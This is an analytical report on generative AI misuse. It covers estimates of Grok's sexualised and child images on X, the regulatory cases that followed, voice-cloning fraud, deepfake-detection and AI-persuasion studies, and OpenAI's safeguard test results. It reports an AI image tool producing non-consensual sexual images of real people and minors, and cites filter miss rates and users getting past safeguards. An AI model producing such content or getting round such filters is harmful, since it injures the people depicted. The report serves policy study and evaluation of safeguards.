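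X Corp. later told the Canadian office that its measures had roughly halved Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations", but did not give the original total. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

### Two estimates of the number of images

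On the same day, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published very different estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had posted on X.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted in that period | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
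| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share judged sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used an AI model, which, according to Red Hot Cyber, scored 95% on a measure that combines the share of its positive results that are right with the share of true cases it finds. CCDH's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that the model classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. CCDH then applied that proportion to all 4.6 million images.

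The different dates explain little of the gap. CCDH's total was about 200,000 images higher, so even if all the extra images were sexualised, they would account for only a sixth of the gap. Leaving out men and children explains more of it. In AI Forensics' sample, women were 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same share applied to CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million of them showed women.

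The rest of the gap probably comes from how each group defined sexual images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photograph could count. The Times described its own figure as conservative.

With a sample of 20,000, random sampling error would typically move CCDH's total by only about 30,000 images in either direction. A systematic mistake by the AI model, or a narrower definition, could move it by hundreds of thousands.

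### What the estimates leave out

Neither group measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures of people Grok invented. It may also include pictures that users requested of themselves, as Musk had. The Times' models also classified each image only by its content.

AI Forensics provides indirect evidence that many of the edits were abusive. It collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and found that 95% were replies to other people's posts. About 83% of the requesters appeared to be male. This fits the many complaints from women whose photographs strangers had altered, but it can't show what share of the 3 million images involved a real person who objected.

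The estimates also don't count victims, and one woman may appear in a single image or in hundreds. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person. Grok produced far more files, but most of the forum's videos were probably much more explicit than a picture of someone in a swimsuit, and neither estimate includes a number of people to compare with the 3,800.

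CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, checked each by hand, and scaled the number up to about 23,000. Because 101 is a small number, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This presents a central estimate as a minimum and counts every sexualised image as abuse material, although the legal definition varies by country and CCDH's category included children in swimwear.

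AI Forensics reported that 2% of its sample, about 400 images, showed people who appeared to be under 18. This is four times CCDH's share, but the two figures are compatible because AI Forensics counted apparent minors in any kind of image.

Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct URL.

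Both estimates cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. xAI told the Canadian office that it had no reliable way to count abusive images made with its own app and website. The only official count from either company is of the 126 posts X Corp. had removed by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. That count depends on people noticing and reporting images, so it can't be used to estimate how many Canadians Grok's users had targeted.

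Even with all these gaps, the share of sexualised images is far higher than the flagging rate of under 0.05% among DALL·E 2's early users. The two figures use different definitions, so their ratio means little, but the difference in misuse is too large for definitions to explain. Although both systems made images, OpenAI had discouraged realistic faces, while xAI gave people a button for editing strangers' photographs. This supports the view that developers should restrict particular functions instead of a whole medium.

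### The investigations and lawsuits

Almost a year later, most of the official cases about Grok remain undecided.

| Case | Start | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's and Indonesia's temporary bans | January 2026 | Lifted by early February |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | Open, with no finding as of 14 October |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | 15 January | Complaint upheld on 11 June, but not resolved |
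| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Undecided on 2 December |

Of these authorities, only Canada's has published a finding. X Corp. and xAI argued that users were responsible for obtaining consent because they wrote the prompts. The Canadian office rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. It found that they could have added strong safeguards before the launch, at comparable cost, and still offered an image editor.

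The office recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend it, but they committed to yearly outside audits and regular monitoring for sexual deepfakes. By June they had added several layers of protection, but the office kept the complaint open because the companies had not shown that these worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that the commissioner wanted stronger powers to make xAI comply.

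Ofcom's case bears on how companies release new features because British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had done so. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, Ofcom, 2026). It set aside the duties on protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

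The British investigation into X leaves out Grok's standalone app and website, where xAI's restrictions were weakest. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok as a standalone tool.

The European Union has a similar rule about assessing risks in advance. The European Commission will examine whether X submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok functions that could seriously change the platform's risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that X had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

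State officials in the United States first responded with letters. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). The North Carolina Department of Justice announced a joint demand from 35 attorneys general on 23 January (*Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action in March. Barmann noted in November that California had given no update on its investigation (*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026).

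Virginia and Oregon then sued under their consumer protection laws. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, and two companies that formerly used the xAI name. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and then misled the public about the protections that remained. It also claims that limiting the tool to subscribers in January "simply made that generation profitable", as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported.

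Oregon goes further and argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for releasing an image editor too early, even if it had made no false promises about safety. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The total would depend on what the courts count as a violation.

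The companies reply that they prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent, and that users deliberately bypassed the safeguards. They also say they have tightened their protections and work with the police. The states' allegations remain unproven, and both complaints rely heavily on news investigations.

### AI-generated images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, counts only material that its analysts have found and assessed. For 2025 it reported 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. It placed about two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law.

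The true number of videos must be higher, because analysts can't see private collections or every hidden forum. Part of the rise may come from changes in where analysts searched, but better searching is unlikely to explain an increase from 13 to more than 3,000 in one year. Video models improved greatly over the same period, and several had open weights.

The IWF's earlier work on still images shows why analysts need to assess what they find. In 2023 the IWF found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted on one dark-web forum within a month. Analysts selected the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. The number of images found was almost seven times the number confirmed as illegal.

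The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes illegal images of girls that forum users said they had made with Grok. These were more extreme than the pictures Grok had posted on X. The evidence that Grok made them is the users' own word, and they may be mistaken or boasting.

Counts of files understate the harm to a recognisable child, because a single image may affect that child for years. They can also overstate the number of victims, because one offender can generate hundreds of images of a child who does not exist. Those images are still illegal in Britain.

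### Voice cloning and fraud

There is much less evidence on harm from cloned voices, but individual cases show that losses can be severe. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to imitate senior colleagues. The fraudsters faked both faces and voices, so it is unclear whether a cloned voice alone would have been enough.

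Official fraud totals cover far more than cloning. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. That total covers scams by anyone who posed as a relative, a company or an official, whether by phone, email or text message, and it does not separate calls that used a cloned voice. Losses from cloned voices could therefore be large or very small. Many victims never report a fraud, so the real losses to impostor scams are probably higher than the total.

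Surveys are a weak measure of how common AI voice scams are. McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries in 2023, and one in four said that they or someone they knew had experienced one. But few people who receive such a call can check how the caller produced the voice, so they may blame AI for a human mimic on a bad line or never find out that a voice was cloned. Respondents could also include scams on people they knew, so several could report the same one.

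Fraudsters often mix media, which makes it harder to attribute the harm to any one medium. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) found that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were displayed billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered content to make a public figure appear to have profited from an investment. Victims then usually entered their payment details on a fraudulent web page. A fake video might win the victim's trust, but the fraud also needs an advertising account, a written offer and a way to collect the money. The Commission did not report how many of the advertisements used AI, and its findings are preliminary.

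The case for restricting voice cloning rests mainly on what the technology makes possible and on a few serious incidents. That may be enough to justify a consent check, which is little trouble for honest users, but it is weaker support for withholding a voice model for years. Police and banks could improve the evidence by recording whether victims heard a voice they recognised and by testing whether any recordings are synthetic.

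### What reported misuse looked like in 2023 and early 2024

Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to compare misuse across all media in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024). They classified about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common tactics involved imitating real people or fabricating evidence. Most incidents needed little technical skill, because people used widely available tools for things those tools already did well. Sophisticated attacks on AI systems were much rarer.

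This supports the worry about the use of real people's likenesses, and it suggests that easy access matters more than expert ability. However, the sample comes heavily from media reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of a president than a fraudulent email improved by a chatbot. Victims of intimate imagery may also avoid publicity. The percentages therefore describe the misuse that became news and can't serve as rates of misuse overall. The sample also predates GPT-4o's image generator, Sora and Grok Imagine.

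### Why harm from text is hard to compare

Text causes serious harm too, but it leaves less visible evidence. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text message, according to the Federal Trade Commission. People wrote such messages long before chatbots existed, and a victim can't tell whether AI wrote a particular one. A fraudster can also send one AI-written message to 100,000 people, so a count of harmful outputs would record only one even if hundreds of people fell for it.

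Harmful advice is even harder to count. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed. Some may have received good advice or gone on to seek help, and others may have got worse. Bereaved families have sued OpenAI over conversations that they say contributed to a death, leaving courts to decide what part the chatbot played.

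An intimate deepfake itself wrongs the person it depicts, while the harm from generated text usually depends on whether a reader believes the message or follows the advice. This makes it much easier to connect an image model to its victims, but it doesn't show that image models harm more people than text models.

Public misuse is easier to count than private misuse, which also skews the comparison. Researchers could estimate Grok's output within two weeks because the pictures were public, but they can't search private chatbot conversations in the same way, or see what people make with Grok's own app or with an image model on a laptop. Companies could narrow this gap by publishing how many confirmed victims and serious incidents they find per million users of each function. Outsiders could then compare a photo editor with a voice cloner or a text chatbot, and see whether a restriction had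 reduced harm or only moved it somewhere private.

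## Whether synthetic images, voices and videos deceive and persuade more than text

Much of the case for a longer wait before release assumes that a fake recording deceives or persuades people more than the same lie in writing. Counts of abusive images and fraud losses don't show whether this is true. Researchers have tested three versions of the assumption: that people can't tell synthetic media from real recordings, that they more readily believe an event happened if they have seen or heard it, and that a recording changes their opinions or behaviour more than text would. The answers can differ. For example, a viewer may take a fake speech for a real one without changing their opinion, because it tells them nothing new about a politician they already dislike.

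### Telling synthetic media from real media

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Range of uncertainty | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |

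The ranges overlap too much to rank the media, but they suggest that machine-written text, like synthetic pictures and sound, is not easy to spot. The mistakes have different consequences, though. A reader loses little by not noticing that a chatbot wrote an accurate article, while a viewer who takes a synthetic video for news footage believes in an event that never happened.

The researchers last searched for papers in October 2024, before the current video generators came out. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0, on silent five-second clips of one person speaking. People caught 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other deepfake collections, which rely more on swapped faces and animated lips.

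The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, overstates this result. People correctly recognised 76% of the real clips and called the other 24% fake. If they had been guessing, they would have called about 24% of the fake clips fake too, but they caught 52.6%. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would be right about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but far too unreliable for checking evidence.

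Other tests of recent video models gave similar figures. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and they judged 62.5% correctly. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% accuracy among 87 people, but accuracy depended heavily on how a clip was made. Viewers recognised 79% of the still pictures animated by LTX Video as synthetic, but only 43% of the clips Veo 3 made from a written description. With only six clips per method, a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted these figures.

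Both teams chose realistic clips, so people might do better on a generator's average output. They also removed the sound, which could have contained clues, and told participants to look for AI. People scrolling through a feed get no such instruction. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes an older study by Lovato and colleagues that asked viewers how much they liked a video before asking whether the person in it was real. The viewers were right 51% of the time.

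Synthetic still images are at least as hard to detect. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on difficult pictures, including carefully chosen Midjourney images, and found 54% accuracy. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, had 2,203 students rate real and synthetic faces. The students did no better than chance, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a much older generator, so synthetic faces were already hard to identify before current image models existed.

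A cloned voice has to meet a stricter standard than a synthetic face of an invented person, because it must sound like one specific person. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings of public figures and decided whether the speaker was the same. When one recording was a clone of the person in the other, listeners judged them to be the same person in 59% of responses. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which fake voices passed as the real person's about 80% of the time. The two studies used different voices and tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that cloning has got worse.

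Listeners may accept that a voice is a particular person's and still notice that it sounds artificial. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people classified both real and synthetic voices and faces significantly better than chance.

### More media can mean more clues

Groh and colleagues showed 501 people the same political speeches in different forms. Half the speeches were real and half were fabrications attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Participants correctly identified speeches as real or fabricated 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound. With a transcript, they could judge only the content of the speech, without a familiar voice or face to check.

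That advantage depends on flaws in the fake. The first set of videos used voice actors. When Groh and colleagues made better versions with 2023 software, 302 new participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice. Generators have improved a great deal since then, so the 86% is now mainly of historical interest. Visible or audible faults can still expose a fake, so adding a poor voice to a believable lie can make it easier to detect.

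Newer evidence on social media posts is consistent with this. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) measured how well people could tell AI-made posts from human ones, on a scale where zero means guessing. Participants scored 0.87 for posts with only text and 2.83 for posts with text and pictures, partly because the pictures often didn't match the words. They also responded more favorably to AI-written text than to AI-made visuals.

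### Believing that an event happened

The best evidence that people trust video more than writing comes from experiments with real footage. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, reported in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. One experiment used political adverts and the other used popular videos about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly gave a participant the video, a detailed transcript or nothing. They then asked those who got the video or transcript whether the event in it was real, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had actually called for free public college.

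Video raised belief more than the transcript did, by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in one experiment and 0.28 in the other. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Recordings were therefore somewhat more convincing as evidence. A fake that looked as good as real footage could have the same advantage, but Wittenberg and colleagues didn't test fakes.

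Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that deepfake video deceived people no more often than audio or text. With industry partners and a professional actor, they invented a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a former candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, and placed it in an imitation Facebook feed as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. It deceived 42% of those who saw the video, 44% of those who heard the audio and 42% of those who read the text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The experiment had a representative sample of 5,724 Americans but took place in autumn 2020, so it can't show how often today's videos would deceive people.

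The content of a fake mattered more than its medium. In a second task, only 21% of participants spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation. People judge a video partly by what they already know, so a dramatic false event is easier to rule out.

Another experiment found a large advantage for video. *The power of video fake news in today's society* (The Brighter Side, 2021), a reprint of a Penn State University announcement, reported that 58% of people who watched a false story in a messaging app believed it, compared with 48% of those who heard it and 33% of those who read it. Barari and colleagues' scandal appeared in a public feed instead. Together, the two results suggest that video's advantage varies with the story and the setting, and that neither figure represents fakes in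 general.

Synthetic footage can also make a message less credible. In one study in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated the credibility of a baseline video at 6.18 on average and a version with synthetic pictures and narration at 5.64. This modest difference runs counter to the fear that synthetic media are always more convincing.

### Changing opinions

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with each message. Video's advantage over the transcript shrank to 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 53rd or 54th percentile. Reading the transcript shifted attitudes by about as much compared with reading nothing. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may still have more effect in real life because more people stop to watch it. The experiment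 could not test this because participants had no feed to scroll past.

OpenAI looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o's voice before releasing it widely. It tested persuasion by text and by voice against thresholds it had set in advance, and rated the voice low risk, while the text "marginally crossed into medium risk".

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | AI-written articles or a chatbot | AI audio clips or a spoken conversation |
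| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | A recorded human speaker or a conversation with a person |
| Opinions measured | Selected political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
| Result | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Clips had 78% of the human effect, conversations 65% |
| Rating | Medium, marginally | Low |

More than 3,800 people took part in the voice tests, all in US states without a close Senate race. When OpenAI surveyed them again a week later, almost no effect remained (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

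These tests weaken persuasion as a reason for releasing GPT-4o's voice later than its text. OpenAI gave the model an overall rating of medium because of its text, which was already on sale, while it was still limiting voice to a small trial. Its red teamers had worried that false information might be more persuasive in an emotional or emphatic voice. The tests don't prove that GPT-4o persuaded people better in writing than in speech, because OpenAI used different questions and human comparisons for each. They also used an unfamiliar AI voice, so they don't show what a clone of a voice the listener trusts could do.

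### Text chatbots as persuaders

Since then, the most striking results on persuasion have come from text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with a chatbot for an average of about nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4o moved their opinions 41% more than a fixed AI-written message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The full project included nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI.

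AEI also described an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Many political adverts are videos, so this is rough evidence that a text conversation can persuade people more than a short video, although the conversation also held their attention for longer.

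*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with skilled people in 18,978 typed conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did paid research and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, though the canvassers had to type rather than speak.

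The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell to zero.

At an ordinary speaking pace of around 150 words a minute, one of those 294-word replies would take about two minutes to hear, and most people can read it faster. A talking chatbot might therefore lose some of the advantage that a typing one has, unless a warm or familiar voice makes up for it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) did, and found that an AI could persuade people aloud, but its audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript. The large studies show that text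 chatbots can out-argue people, but not whether the same chatbots would do better or worse with a voice.

How much an AI model changes people's attitudes is also a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI models and conversation styles and found that those that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. In its second study, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective way to get them to act. A voice or video model that scores low for changing attitudes could therefore still, in principle, change behaviour.

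A chatbot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reported an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are still easier to use on a large scale.

A developer worried about mass political persuasion has little reason to restrict voice and video but not text. Restricting only the largest text models would not be enough either. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports a warning from Kobi Hackenburg that fine-tuning can make even a tiny model that is easy to obtain match the persuasive power of a company's largest private one.

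### One cloned voice and one listener

Average effects on opinion are a poor measure of the harm from fraud, because a scam can do serious damage by deceiving only a few people. Suppose a criminal clones the voices of 1,000 people and calls their parents, and 995 of the parents hang up. A survey of all 1,000 parents would find that the calls had almost no effect on average, but five families might have lost their savings. The employee at Arup transferred about $25 million after being deceived by one video call.

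Hendrix (2021), in *Researchers*, made the same objection to reading Wittenberg and colleagues' results as reassurance about deepfakes. A viewer who mistakes a fake video for a real one may act on it without changing any political view. Belief is the relevant measure for fraud, and it is where video had its clearest advantage. The victim only has to believe the video until the payment goes through.

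Fraud also happens under different conditions from a laboratory test. Tang and Groh's listeners had a real recording to compare with the clone. A frightened parent has only a memory of the voice, hears the call over a bad phone line, and is pressed to decide quickly. But parents know their children's voices better than most people know a public figure's, and they can hang up and call back. The 59% of responses in which a clone passed is therefore not an estimate of how often real calls succeed.

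A fraudster can also choose the medium that suits the lie. Text is cheaper to send to thousands of strangers, while a cloned voice is more useful for impersonating someone the victim knows. Expert opinion fits this division. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated video the most threatening medium overall, at 6.19 out of 7, and text the least, at 5.57. But they rated text highest for health, where false claims mostly spread in writing, and audio highest for finance, although audio's lead was too small to be sure of. These ratings reflect what experts fear, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments.

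Persuasion tests are irrelevant to sexual deepfakes, which can harm the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. The strongest reasons to restrict image, voice and video models more than text models are therefore that they can be used to copy a real person's likeness and to deceive particular people.

### Dismissing real recordings

Good fakes can also help people who falsely claim that genuine evidence is fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found across several studies that politicians could regain support by falsely claiming that reports of real scandals were fake, and that this worked among supporters of different parties. The denials were less believable against video than against written reports, so as of 2024 video still had more credibility to lose as fakes improved.

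People already reject real footage they dislike. Barari and colleagues showed participants a genuine clip of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a deal after the election. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats thought it was authentic. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. These results don't show that deepfakes caused the partisan disbelief, since people dismissed unwelcome news long before they had heard of synthetic video.

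Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* gives more direct evidence of confusion, from an experiment with a deepfake of Obama. Viewers who saw a deceptively edited version were much more likely to be unsure whether it was real than viewers who saw the full video, which revealed the trick, but they were no more likely to believe that Obama had insulted Trump. Viewers can also doubt genuine recordings. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, they recognised real footage of natural scenery as real only about 48% of the time.

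In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, the philosopher Tom Sorell (2022) argues that the danger of a few fakes casting doubt on all video is overstated, because recordings were never the only check on what people say. Witnesses, documents and other footage can still confirm an event. His argument works well for a public speech in front of hundreds of people, but less well for a private conversation that one person recorded on a phone.

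Withholding a single model does little to prevent false denials, because a politician who disowns a real recording needs only an audience that knows convincing fakes exist. Public warnings about deepfakes may even make such denials more believable. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that when participants couldn't tell whether an image was real, 70% of those who had judged everyday scenes said they tended to call it AI-generated, as did 89% of those who had judged more specialised scenes.

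## What a delay achieves and how well safeguards work

A delay protects people after a model's release only if the developer has used the time to build safeguards that work. Companies usually layer these safeguards. They filter the training data, check what users type and upload and what the model produces, block the likenesses of real people, mark the output as AI-made, and watch for accounts that keep breaking the rules. OpenAI has published test results for several of these layers, mostly for GPT-4o's voice and the two versions of Sora.

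Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of forbidden items that it catches, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are in fact forbidden. A filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall but be useless, so a developer needs both figures.

### Filtering the training data

OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material from Sora's training data, since a model trained without pornography should be worse at making it. But OpenAI wrote of GPT-4o that most effective safeguards come after the first stage of training, because filtering data can't deal with harms that depend on context. For example, a model can learn what a politician looks like from ordinary portraits.

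*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested whether developers could prevent an image model from producing child abuse imagery by removing pictures of children from its training data. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the models with a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. Current detectors failed to find every child in a dataset. When even a small percentage of the pictures remained, some prompting methods produced the substitute with only a few more attempts than they needed on an unfiltered model. Even perfect filtering would not protect a model with open weights, because users can restore the concept by fine-tuning. Filtering also made the models worse at generating harmless pictures of children.

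Filtering training data can discourage casual abuse even when it doesn't stop a determined abuser. People built far fewer sexual models on the version of Stable Diffusion with filtered data, but those counts reflect only what thousands of users bothered to do. The glasses test looks bleaker because it shows what a persistent user could do.

Developers also have to filter training data before they train the model. 404 Media's *OpenAI can't fix Sora's copyright infringement problem* pointed out that removing copyrighted material from a finished model would require expensive retraining. The same applies to sexual content, so a company that discovers the problem shortly before launch can't fix it by delaying the release by a month.

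### Checking prompts and uploads

For Sora, OpenAI compared every uploaded picture and video with known child abuse material. It also built a classifier to recognise people under 18 and tested it on nearly 5,000 images.

| Kind of image | Images tested | Classed as a real child | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | Reject |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | Allow |
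| Fictitious adult, such as a cartoon | 965 | 7 | Allow |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | Allow |

The classifier caught 97.9% of the images of realistic children and missed 34. Its precision was only 81%, because it rejected 366 images that OpenAI meant to allow, mostly of fictitious children. Those errors are easier to accept, since refusing to animate a cartoon does much less harm than animating a photograph of a real child. OpenAI warned that age-prediction models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, so the classifier would block adults in those groups more often.

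The model itself can also refuse a request. GPT-4o scored 0.95 for safety in text and 0.93 in audio, which suggests that refusals taught in text carry over to speech and that a developer doesn't have to use a delay to teach them all again. GPT-4o also didn't refuse harmless requests more often in audio than in text. However, OpenAI scored only transcripts of the replies, so the results don't cover tone of voice.

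Combinations of media are harder to judge. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that turn a picture and a written prompt into a video, includes a picture of hands beside a knife. One prompt produces a video of the hands chopping vegetables, and another produces a video of self-harm. In three categories, including sexual content and privacy, filters that checked the prompt caught more than filters that checked the picture. Sora's custom filter examined prompts, uploads and outputs together, so it could catch a harmful combination of harmless parts.

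### Checking outputs

In OpenAI's test of about 200 forbidden requests for nudity or suggestive content, Sora's checks on prompts and uploads stopped 97.25%, and the full set of checks, including those on the finished video, stopped 97.59%. The miss rate fell only from 2.75% to 2.41%, whereas it would have fallen to under 0.3% if the output checks had caught nine in ten of the videos that reached them. It isn't safe to assume that two layers fail independently, because requests that get past one filter may also be harder for the next to catch. But only five or six test requests reached the output checks, which is too few to judge those checks by.

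If a video service receives 5,000 forbidden requests a day and its safeguards miss 2.41% of them, about 120 produce a video. That rate comes from only about five failures in 200 tests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 40 to 290 videos a day.

A test with about 3,600 requests would narrow the range to roughly 95 to 145 videos a day, and a company could run one during a short delay. But more tests of the same kind would not correct a biased sample. OpenAI drew its test prompts from early users, red teamers and GPT-4, and real abusers may ask for different things.

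The miss rate also describes single requests, but a person can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 2.41% chance of success, someone who made 30 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a developer has to limit repeated attempts as well as improve its filters.

For Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model without its usual refusals, then measured how well the filters sorted the results.

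| Category | Forbidden content missed | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |

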